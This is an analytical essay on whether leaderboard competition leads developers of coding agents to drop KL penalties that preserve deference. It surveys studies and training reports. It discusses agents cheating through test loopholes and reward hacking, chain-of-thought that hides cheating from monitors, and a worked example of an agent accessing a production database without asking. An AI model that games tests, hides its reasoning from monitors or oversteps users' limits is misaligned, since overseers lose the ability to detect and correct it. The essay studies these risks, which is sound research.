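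### Leaderboards as contests

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who each divide their investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, to raise their win rate against rivals. The leaderboard gives each capability a weight. An improvement raises the win rate most when two developers are close, because a small gain is then most likely to turn a loss into a win. Improving a capability with a weight of zero does not raise the win rate, however much users would value the improvement. The model does not include deference, but deference would have a weight of zero on a leaderboard that ignores it.

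In this model, the remedy would be for the leaderboard to score deference and give it some weight. That is easier to arrange than an agreement among developers, since the people who run a leaderboard choose the weights.

Raman and colleagues also found that the gap between the first and tenth models on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Under the model, this should make each point more valuable. But developers also kept distinct strengths. Anthropic's models, for instance, did persistently worse in the English category than their overall standing suggested. A developer with a distinct strength can compete on that instead of chasing the same score as everyone else.

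### When buyers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It considers a market in which one company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model misbehaves, the agency using it suffers the loss of reputation or the fine. Each agency can buy extra safety training to make accidents rarer. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others.

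Tsoy's model differs from the racing models because it assumes that safety helps a firm compete. In it, extra safety training lowers the firm's own costs and doesn't make the model less useful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, safety always reduces a team's chance of winning. A training constraint could fit either description. If it lowers an agent's benchmark score, higher prices can make up for the loss, but only if buyers notice that the agent respects their limits and pay more for it.

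In Tsoy's main model, the competing firms all buy from a single provider. The provider doesn't pay directly for accidents and may invest too little in safety because its fees can't capture the full value of that work. The model also leaves out catastrophic accidents. It therefore gives some reason to expect companies that use coding agents to pay for safeguards, but less reason to expect the agents' developers to keep a constraint on training.

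### Whether rank pays

All of these incentives depend on V, the value of first place. Ganhotra reports that companies use coding scores to choose tools, but doesn't measure how often they do so or how much a higher rank is worth.

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) is based on interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. It reports that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, which one participant described as a prior that narrows the search. By the paper's own count, however, only three described using a leaderboard to filter models, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and several waited to see whether others adopted a new model before trying it. All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes to fixed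 benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Eight academics do not represent companies buying coding agents well, but if companies choose in a similar way, a launch score affects their choices only indirectly, if at all, by influencing the people who make the recommendations.

Usage data cover many more buyers. Most of these data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini scored higher on the coding benchmark Aider polyglot, 72.9% to 60.4%, and cost less than half as much for input text. Its usage rose quickly after its release but stayed below Claude's. The comparison is imperfect because Google at first limited how much each customer could use Gemini, and the data end within weeks of its release.

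*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) follows the same marketplace through 2025 and adds data from Microsoft's cloud service. The most-used model usually stayed on top for only a few months. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play accepted much weaker ones. Developers therefore probably compete harder on capability for coding agents than for most other products. But programmers may find the most capable model by trying several, without looking at a launch table.

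Old models can also keep their users after better ones appear. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports continuing demand for earlier versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and suggests that a company has reason to stay with a version once it has tested and tuned its software around it.

Price seems to matter at least as much as rank. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter usage in January 2026 to 23% in July. American models still led the main capability index at that point. Their total usage grew, but usage of cheaper models grew faster.

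Financial markets react to launches, though it is hard to tell what they are reacting to. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares tend to move with AI news to companies whose shares do not. The first group outperformed the second by about 1.1% in the three trading days around 29 major model releases, and by about 0.3% around 36 releases from less prominent developers. These results measure a release's effect on the wider market and give little evidence of how a higher benchmark score affects the developer.

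The most striking case is the launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Until then, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the same index came from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Taboga reports that over the days around the launch, Zhipu's shares fell by 35.1% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, by 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost less than 2%. If losing first place caused even a small part of Zhipu's fall, V is large for a company that sells little besides its models. But Taboga treats these figures as descriptive, because the falls coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Investors also learned about K3's price and openness at the same time as its scores.

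The same launch provides a hint about L. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 could be too proactive when instructions were ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, which is a weakness in deference. Within days, demand was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. Buyers may not have known about the warning, or may have thought the problem minor, but the weakness evidently didn't stop them from signing up.

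There is little direct evidence that launch scores affect purchases, usage or investment. Better models tend to have both higher scores and more users, so a correlation between scores and usage does not show whether users are responding to the score or to the model's ability. A useful test would be to see whether buyers switch when published scores change but the models do not. Scores changed in this way when Terminal-Bench moved from version 3.0 to 4.0, which put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. If buyers follow the leaderboard, some should have switched to Fable 5, but no published study appears to have checked.

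The limited evidence suggests that developers are rewarded more for being near the top than for being first. Raman and colleagues matched OpenRouter usage to LM Arena ratings where they could, and found that models within 150 points of the leader received 70% of the matched usage. A 150-point gap is wide enough that voters would prefer the leader about seven times in ten. Many models fall within it, including some of the cheaper ones that took usage from the American laboratories.

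This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose buyers will consider any model that scores no more than 5 points below its rival. If the two developers are equally able and each score has an error of 2 points, the chances are as follows.

| Score cost of the constraint | Chance of ranking first | Chance of being no more than 5 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 96% |
| 1 point | 36% | 92% |
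| 2 points | 24% | 86% |
| 5 points | 4% | 50% |

A one-point constraint now loses the developer 4 percentage points instead of 14, while a five-point constraint loses it 46 either way. Developers may still act on the belief that only first place counts. But a developer that went by the usage data would have little commercial reason to drop a one-point constraint, and as much reason as before to drop a five-point one.

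## What a KL penalty does, costs and protects

A KL penalty can lower a model's benchmark score by one point, five points or not at all, depending on its strength and how the developer builds it into training. The same choices determine how much of the original model's behaviour it preserves.

### The objective and its solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. With a KL penalty, training maximises this quantity instead:

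expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref give to the same output. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y produced by the trained policy. It is zero if the policies are identical and large if the trained policy often does things that the reference policy almost never does. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

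This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here R(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) proves the result for a finite set of candidate outputs. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another brings no gain. That holds only if R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every output, and rearranging this gives the formula.

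Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the resulting rule:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the original odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on β and the difference in reward.

### Asking first and pushing on

Suppose the shop agent from the earlier example can either ask first, checking with the engineer before accessing the production database, or push on without checking. The reference policy asks first in 90% of attempts and pushes on in 10%. Asking first passes the tests 50% of the time and pushing on passes them 70% of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. Before training, the agent therefore passes 52% of the time.

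| β | Probability of pushing on | Success rate | Score cost of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 52.4% | 17.6 points |
| 0.1 | 45% | 59.0% | 11.0 points |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 70.0% | under 0.01 points |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 70.0% | none |

At β = 0.1, for example, the original odds of pushing on are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, gives new odds of 7.4 to 9, a probability of 45%. The agent doesn't go to 100% because, past 45%, pushing on more often adds more penalty than reward. A policy that always pushes on has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, from the reference policy. Its reward of 0.7 minus a penalty of 0.23 is 0.47, which is less than the reference policy's 0.52.

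In this example, the penalty lowers the benchmark score only to the extent that it keeps the agent asking. At β = 0.02, it has almost no effect on either. Real training is less tidy, because most of what changes is skill. The penalty applies equally to a useful debugging technique and a forbidden login if the reference policy rarely tried either, so it may also lower the score by suppressing changes that have nothing to do with deference.

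Most of the experiments below use coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.02, and under the formula such penalties look very weak. At β = 0.02, a behaviour that passes 20 percentage points more often than the alternative has its odds multiplied by about 22,000. An agent that originally did it once in a million attempts would end up doing it in about 2% of them. But the formula describes the result of training until nothing more can improve. Developers stop well before that, and a weak penalty can still slow the drift in the meantime. Coefficients from different recipes are also hard to compare, because many recipes rescale their rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

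### When the reference policy is the problem

If the starting probabilities are reversed, so that the reference policy pushes on in 90% of attempts, training raises this to 92% at β = 1 and 98.5% at β = 0.1. The penalty does not help here, because the reference policy already behaves badly.

A KL penalty can also preserve most of a bad behaviour after the developer has fixed the reward. Suppose the developer adds a test that checks whether the production database is unchanged, and pushing on now passes only 30% of the time. Without a penalty, training would eliminate pushing on. The agent would still do it in 88% of attempts with β = 1, and in 55% with β = 0.1.

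*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma in general terms. If the reference policy is good enough, staying close to it can achieve the true goal better than optimizing a flawed reward without the penalty. If the reference policy is poor, the penalty limits how much the trained policy can improve, and lowering β to loosen that limit lets the policy exploit the reward's flaws.

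The choice of reference policy therefore matters as much as β. A developer that teaches its model to respect users' limits before training it on coding tasks can use the penalty to preserve that behavior. The penalty can't do this if the developer teaches the behavior only after the coding stage, because the reference policy for that stage lacks it.

### Clipping and moving reference policies

Many training recipes also use *clipping*, which is easy to confuse with a KL penalty. Clipping compares the policy with the version that produced the latest batch of attempts. Once an update has made a rewarded action more likely than it was in that version by a set percentage, the objective gives no further credit for increasing its probability. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets this limit at 20%.

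The next batch comes from the updated policy, and the 20% limit is then measured from that policy. An action that the agent takes once in a thousand attempts could become a fifth more likely in every round and pass one half after 35 rounds. Han and colleagues train for 500 steps. Clipping would not prevent this drift, whereas a KL penalty would still compare the policy in round 35 with the one from before round 1. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that clipping mainly limits the statistical noise that comes from reusing a batch after the policy has changed. A developer that drops the KL penalty and keeps clipping therefore keeps training steady from one update to the next, but no longer penalizes drift from the original policy.

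Some KL penalties also lack a fixed anchor. In Kaddour's experiments, the penalty measures distance from the version that produced the latest batch. Other recipes use a frozen reference policy but periodically replace it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that k stages of this training at strength β have the same solution as a single stage at strength β/k. After ten stages at β = 1, the shop agent would push on in 45% of attempts, and after 50 stages it would do so almost always.

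These resets can improve training. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Standard training makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers, even while the average reward keeps rising. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final policy only starts to counteract the decline after the response has become rare. With resets, the developer can use a strong penalty within each stage and still eventually reach the best policy.

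A developer seeking higher benchmark scores may therefore reset the reference policy rather than remove the KL penalty. Its published recipe would still list the penalty, but the agent could drift as far from its original policy as the reward favors. Checking only whether a recipe includes a KL penalty would miss that drift.

### Training with and without the penalty

Several studies have trained the same model with and without a KL penalty. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems that include pictures. Han and colleagues used a smaller model and written mathematics. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer questions about distances and positions in videos. Kaddour trained a tiny model to reverse a sequence of symbols, with a reward only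 if the whole sequence was right. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, included a test of *asynchronous* training, in which the attempts come from a version of the model several updates old. Large training runs often work this way to avoid waiting for slow attempts to finish.

| Study | Model and task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista | 60.5% | 64.1% |
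| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVerse | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, average of five maths benchmarks (β = 0.001) | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, questions about videos (β = 0.0001) | Stable | Collapsed |
| Kaddour | Small transformer, reversing seven symbols | 85.5% | 33.4% |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, number puzzles, asynchronous (β = 0.005) | Stable | Unstable |

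Hong and colleagues report the clearest case of a KL penalty lowering a score, by 3.6 points on MathVista, though they give no value for β. The unpenalised model learned faster at first but then began to lose ground, while the penalised one kept improving. The unpenalised model also did worse on general benchmarks that the training had not targeted, which Hong and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

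They then tried a penalty that is weaker for correct answers to hard questions and close to full strength elsewhere. This model scored 66.1% on MathVista, two points more than the one with no penalty. A well-designed KL penalty can therefore raise a model's score. For coding agents, though, this penalty would be weakest when the model passes a task it nearly always fails, which is where one would expect to find a reward hack.

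The difference in Han and colleagues' comparison is small enough to be due to chance. The choice of questions alone gives each of the two averages a standard error of about 0.4 points. Han and colleagues also tried two other reward formulas. Removing the penalty raised the average by 0.2 points with one and lowered it by 0.8 with the other.

In the remaining comparisons, the penalty kept training from failing. Liao and colleagues needed only a tiny coefficient, and they suggest that their type of task may be the reason. Kaddour's result got worse as the sequence got longer. With eight symbols instead of seven, the model with the penalty was right 72.4% of the time and the model without it 7.5%. Kaddour's penalty uses a moving reference, so the result is evidence that limiting each step helps when success is rare, but not that staying near the original model helps.

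Training a coding agent resembles these harder cases because the agent's attempts are long, which makes asynchronous training attractive, and many tasks give a single reward at the end. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen raised their agent's scores without a KL penalty, even though one might seem indispensable under these conditions, so developers can evidently keep such training stable by other means.

The models in the table have at most 7 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the systems that compete for launch scores. Shah and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with coefficients from 0.05 to 1, and found that lower values gave higher scores. That agrees with the worked example but is weak evidence about the much smaller coefficients that the other studies used.

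### Why the estimate of the KL matters

Two developers can use the same β and get very different results. Nobody can compute the exact divergence for a language model, which would require summing over every text it could write, so training estimates it from sampled outputs. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimates, K1 and K3. For each token, or word fragment, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. K1 is −log r, and K3 is r − 1 − log r. Both are right on average, and K3 usually varies less.

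Training depends more on the gradient of the divergence, the direction in which to adjust the model to reduce it, than on its size. The developer can subtract the estimate of the divergence from the reward, so that an attempt far from the reference policy receives a lower reward, or add it to the loss, the quantity that the update directly reduces.

For K1, the second option does nothing on average. Suppose the shop agent pushes on with probability p and otherwise asks first. It pushes on in a share p of attempts, where the slope of log p is 1/p, so those attempts contribute 1. It asks first in a share 1 − p of attempts, where the slope of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), so those contribute −1. The two cancel whatever the reference policy is. The developer has a KL term in its code and a value for β in its report, but the term only adds noise and doesn't pull the agent towards the reference policy.

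| Estimate and place | Result in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable in many runs, otherwise like no penalty |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β tested |
| K3 in the loss | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward performed considerably better than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's average scores with K1 in the reward were, in relative terms, 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. K3 in the loss is nevertheless the standard choice in GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several attempts at the same task, and Liao and colleagues' formula also uses it.

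Some of the apparent performance loss from a KL penalty may therefore come from a poor implementation. A developer that removed GRPO's usual penalty because the model scored higher without it might have matched that score by moving the penalty into the reward instead.

### Multi-turn software tasks

A search found no controlled comparison of the KL penalty on multi-turn software tasks like those in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses a similar method to test three changes to the training of software agents that get a second attempt after a failure, but the KL penalty is not one of them. One of the changes lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 41.7% to 40.4%. Researchers can therefore run such comparisons on software agents, and they care about effects of little more than a percentage point.

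Published recipes for such agents differ on whether to use the penalty. *One to More, More to One* (2026) puts K1 in the reward to limit drift over many long updates, while *SWE-Master* (2026) removes the penalty to let the model pursue the test reward more aggressively. The agents differ in too many other ways to isolate the penalty's effect on their scores. The third link of the claim, that the constraint lowers scores, is therefore plausible for coding agents but rests on results from mathematics, where the effect ranged from a loss of a few points to a gain.

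### Whether the penalty prevents reward hacking

The case for the penalty as a safeguard is that it stops a model from exploiting a flawed reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on programming problems that the model answers in one go. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for its own confidence instead of for passing tests. A model can easily raise its confidence without writing better programs, and this one became more confident and worse at reasoning.

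A KL penalty of β = 0.005 did not keep training stable when Jin and colleagues rewarded models for confidence, which they measured in four ways. For three of the measures, the unpenalised model ended up filling its answers to the maximum length, and the penalised one shrank them to a fraction of their original length. Final accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty for two of these measures (14.2% against 13.9%, and 14.1% against 13.3%) and lower for the third (12.7% against 13.9%). For the fourth measure, the penalty seemed to slow the decline, but the two runs differed in length. A model rewarded for passing tests stayed stable without a KL penalty and reached 15.4%, so changing the reward helped much more than adding the penalty.

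Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, report a more troubling result in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They call this reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model then does, for instance if it omits a cheat that appears in the answer.

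Researchers trained open-weight models on coding problems with three known loopholes, which the instructions described and asked the model not to use. The model could solve fewer than 2% of the problems honestly, and it was rewarded for passing the tests. Models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty (β = 0.02), but their reasoning differed. In three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32b, the model trained without the penalty tended to write openly about the cheat, while the model trained with it more often wrote innocent-looking reasoning and cheated anyway. Qwen-2.5-32b often hid the cheat even without the penalty, and almost always hid it with the penalty.

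Golechha and colleagues explain that the tests examine only the answer, while the penalty covers every token, including the reasoning. The reference policy rarely writes about exploiting a loophole, so reasoning that does so incurs a penalty. If the model can produce the cheat without first writing about it, it can collect the full reward and incur a smaller penalty by keeping its reasoning ordinary. If it needs to work the cheat out in writing, the reward for passing the tests keeps the cheat visible in its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues checked whether existing models could find known loopholes without reasoning, and the models almost always could.

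Two further experiments support this account, the first only in part. In the first, applying the penalty to the answer but not the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. If the penalty on reasoning were the whole cause, unfaithful reasoning should have disappeared. In the second, slightly reducing the reward when the reasoning was unfaithful made the reasoning faithful, although the model went on cheating. Golechha and colleagues worry that training a model on what its reasoning looks like could have side effects.

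It isn't surprising that β = 0.02 failed to prevent the cheating. Honest attempts almost never passed and cheating usually did, so the difference in reward was close to the maximum. With a difference of 1, the formula multiplies the original odds of cheating by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. No realistic reference policy makes an action rare enough to offset that. A stronger penalty might have worked, but it would also have limited ordinary learning by an amount the experiment didn't measure.

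The hidden reasoning matters because developers try to catch misbehaviour by monitoring what models write. In these runs, the penalty did not stop the cheating and made it harder to see. Whether this happens in commercial training depends on whether the tasks have loopholes and whether developers use a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues note that it is not publicly known whether the leading closed models are trained with one.

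### Better results elsewhere

Other evidence is more favorable to the penalty. *Correlated Proxies*, discussed earlier, supports staying close to a trusted policy, although its method is not the usual KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization* trained models on a learned proxy for the true reward and tracked both. The true reward ended up clearly higher with periodic resets of the reference policy than after a single stage with a fixed one. The formula can't explain this, because it describes only the end point of training. The path training takes also seems to matter, so a penalty could help even when its theoretical end point offers no protection.

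Golechha and colleagues also measured whether learning to cheat made the models misbehave on unrelated tests. Models trained with the KL penalty whose reasoning hid the cheating scored as less misaligned than models trained without the penalty. But models trained with both the penalty and a reward for faithful reasoning scored as more misaligned than the models that hid their cheating. The lower score therefore went with hiding the cheating, not with the penalty alone. Golechha and colleagues raise the possibility that learning to cheat affects a model more deeply when it writes openly about cheating. If so, developers may have to choose between misbehaviour they can see and misbehaviour that spreads less.

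The evidence on forgetting is more straightforward. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with a KL penalty kept abilities that the model trained without one partly lost. Deference that a model learned before its coding training might fade in the same way, and a penalty might slow the loss. But the experiment tested whether a model could still answer general questions about pictures, which is very different from testing whether an agent will stop when an engineer tells it to.

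None of these studies set out to measure deference. Golechha and colleagues come closest, because their instructions explicitly forbade the loopholes, so each cheat also broke a stated limit. But they did not test whether a model accepts correction or interruption, and they gave the model almost no honest way to earn the reward. The shop agent does have an honest way, because asking first works half the time, so the pressure on it is weaker. At β = 0.1, the penalty would keep it asking in more than half its attempts, with a loss of 11 points. No experiment has yet measured how often a real coding agent would ask first in that position.

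## Which developers dropped the KL penalty, and why

Developers often dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models, before they began training agents to use tools on a large scale, according to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, which accompanies a textbook on training language models. *DAPO*, which ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published in March 2025, is an early example from mathematics. The team wanted to match DeepSeek, whose 32-billion-parameter model had scored 47 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With plain GRPO, whose standard formula includes a KL penalty, the team reached only 30. Its own recipe, which has no KL penalty, reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

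*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from the original during training. The penalty is useful when developers train a chatbot on human preferences, because they want to improve its behaviour without changing the model much. A model that learns to reason at length moves far from the original anyway, so the team considered the penalty unnecessary.

That is a good reason to expect the penalty to lower scores, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty is harmless. Removing it risked little in *DAPO*, because the model only wrote solutions to mathematics problems and a simple rule compared the final answer with the known one. The team also never measured the effect of removing the penalty, though it reports the effects of five other changes, added one after another.

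One of those five changes raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 1.28% in one update instead of 1.2%. The team wanted the model to explore unlikely ideas. But a KL penalty also restrains behaviour that the original model rarely showed, so removing the penalty and raising the limit both make it easier for such behaviour to become common.

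### GLM-5

*GLM-5* explains most plainly why a developer removed the KL penalty from a model it launched with coding scores. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published this report on their 744-billion-parameter model in February 2026. The model learned first from example answers, then through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, agentic tasks and general conversation, in that order, and finally through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate other models.

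For the reasoning stage, Zhipu combined GRPO with a technique called IcePop. Large developers usually generate attempts with one piece of software and compute the updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same text. With Zhipu's settings, IcePop ignores any token for which one probability is more than twice the other. Zhipu removed the KL penalty from the original IcePop formula "to accelerate RL improvement". *GLM-5* does not report how much faster training became. The quoted sentence compares the new formula only with IcePop's, so it does not show that Zhipu had used the penalty in earlier models.

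The agentic stage used more than 10,000 software engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks. Its objective has no KL penalty either, and *GLM-5* gives no separate reason. Because training was asynchronous, Zhipu compared each token's current probability with its probability when the agent produced it, and excluded the token from the update if the ratio of the two fell outside a set range.

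Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.28 and the shop agent's command to open the production database is a single token. The agent gave the command a probability of 1% when it made the attempt, and the current model gives it 2%. The ratio is 2, which is outside the range, so the command is left out of the update. If the current probability were 1.1%, the ratio would be 1.1 and the command would be fully included. Like clipping, this mask limits each step but not the total distance from the original model.

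The final stage comes closer to replacing the KL penalty. Training on one goal after another had made the model lose earlier skills, and Zhipu used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers to recover them. The model answers prompts from a teacher's own training set, and each token earns this reward:

log(teacher's probability / model's probability)

This reward, averaged over the model's own answers, equals the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. The final stage therefore applies a KL penalty, with an earlier checkpoint as the reference policy and no task reward to offset it.

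For example, an earlier checkpoint might have asked first in 90% of attempts at the shop task, while the agent now does so in only 20%. The reward would be log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, for asking first and log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, for continuing without asking. Training would make asking first more likely until the agent again did it 90% of the time, when both rewards would be zero. Distillation can therefore undo drift on the prompts it covers, while an ordinary KL penalty would only have slowed it.

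Distillation might not recover deference. Zhipu wanted it to recover skills from the first, imitative stage and from the reasoning and general stages. But Zhipu had trained the reasoning teacher without a KL penalty, and the general teacher came after the agentic stage, so it could have kept any bad behaviour learned there. Prompts about mathematics are also unlikely to teach an agent much about databases. Distillation does pull the model back towards earlier behaviour, but mostly towards that of checkpoints that had already moved away from the original model. *GLM-5* presents distillation as a way to recover abilities, and reports no test of whether it also recovers deference.

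### Zhipu's rivals

Moonshot AI is a close competitor of Zhipu's. Lambert says that its models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no KL penalty and no reference policy. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) partly qualifies this. Its training objective subtracts a multiple of the following quantity for each token:

(log(current probability / previous policy's probability))²

Half of this square is a common estimate of the KL divergence, so Moonshot does penalise change, but relative to the policy that generated the latest attempts rather than a fixed original policy. It also masks tokens whose probability has changed too much, which it calls essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

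*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage for reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences, and DeepSeek kept a KL penalty to a reference policy in its objective. DeepSeek found that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics. DeepSeek does not report the strength it used for coding agents, so the penalty on those tasks may have been very small.

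DeepSeek also fixed the KL penalty. GRPO normally uses the K3 estimate. If the current model has become much less likely than the reference policy to produce a token, K3 can raise the token's probability with a disproportionately large update. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the resulting noise accumulates and makes training unstable. DeepSeek corrected the estimate by weighting each token by how much its probability had changed since the model generated it. This is another reason to suspect that some developers dropped a badly implemented penalty.

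DeepSeek's next model is harder to classify. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialists with GRPO, using settings close to those in its earlier work, which suggests but does not prove that it kept the penalty. It then replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. This stage's objective consists entirely of KL divergences, but they pull the model towards specialists already trained with reinforcement learning. If the coding specialist has learned to persist despite obstacles, the final model will learn to do the same.

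Cursor's Composer 2 is the most useful comparison, because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes highly asynchronous training on coding tasks with a KL term for regularization. Cursor chose the K1 estimate because K3 becomes extremely noisy when the two policies are far apart. The description of the algorithm does not specify the reference policy, the strength of the penalty, or whether the term is added to the reward or the loss. The placement matters because K1 in the loss has no effect on average.

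Cursor also tests how its models handle interruptions, and whether they avoid editing code when a user has only asked a question. Both tests measure something close to deference. But Cursor's report discusses the KL term only as a way to keep training stable, and doesn't connect it with these tests.

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi trained five specialist models for its 375-billion-parameter model, in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) lists "no KL regularization" among the settings for all five and gives no reason. The institute then merged the specialists by combining their weights. The merging method leaves some of the original weights unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays close to the original.

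| Model and date | KL penalty in reasoning training | KL penalty in agentic training | Reason given | Other limits or later stages | Benchmarks featured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, March 2025 | None | No agentic training | Reasoning models move far from the original anyway | Clipping | AIME 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | Yes, though weak or absent in some domains | In the shared objective, strength not given | Domains benefit from different strengths | Clipping, masking of some failed attempts | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and others |
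| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | None | None | Faster improvement (reasoning stage only) | Masking, distillation from earlier checkpoints | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and six others |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, February 2026 | Only to the previous policy | Only to the previous policy | None for omitting a fixed reference | Masking | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and others |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report*, March 2026 | No separate stage | Yes, reference policy not named | Regularization | Frequent updates to the model that generates attempts | CursorBench, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench |
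| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Not stated, settings close to earlier work | Not stated, settings close to earlier work | None | Distillation from specialists | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and others |
| *K2-Horizon*, November 2026 | None | None | None | Capped weights for outdated attempts, merging of specialists | Toolathlon-Verified, SWE-Atlas-QnA and others |

### Regularization after the move to agents

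Lambert says that regularization is becoming popular again with large-scale tool use, but now to limit how far the model in training moves from the version that generated its attempts. The masks in *GLM-5* and the Kimi models do this. He also says that the older penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model is disappearing from agentic recipes, though Composer 2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are at least partial exceptions.

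Lambert worked on one of these recipes, TMax (2026), which trains agents for terminal tasks. The team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so it set the penalty to zero in the final version. Few developers have reported a direct comparison like this on terminal tasks. The result supports the claim that the penalty has a drawback there, but Lambert does not say how much reward was lost or how much the loss would have affected a benchmark score.

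TMax also helps explain why developers turned to the newer limits. Training became less stable when attempts went beyond ten turns, but the team did not see this in attempts of fewer than five. A longer attempt has more points at which the model that generated it and the model in training can differ. A KL penalty, which ties the model to its starting point, doesn't directly address that difference.

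The newer limits may be especially weak against rare actions. Lambert describes a method called DPPO, which masks tokens according to the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio. If the probability of a dangerous command rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, a ratio mask would probably exclude the token from the update because its probability has tripled, while DPPO would probably let the update through because the difference is only 0.02 percentage points. This helps keep training stable, because ratios between tiny probabilities are noisy, but it gives even weaker protection than the ratio mask against behaviour that the original model almost never showed.

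### Memory, asynchronous training and missing benefits

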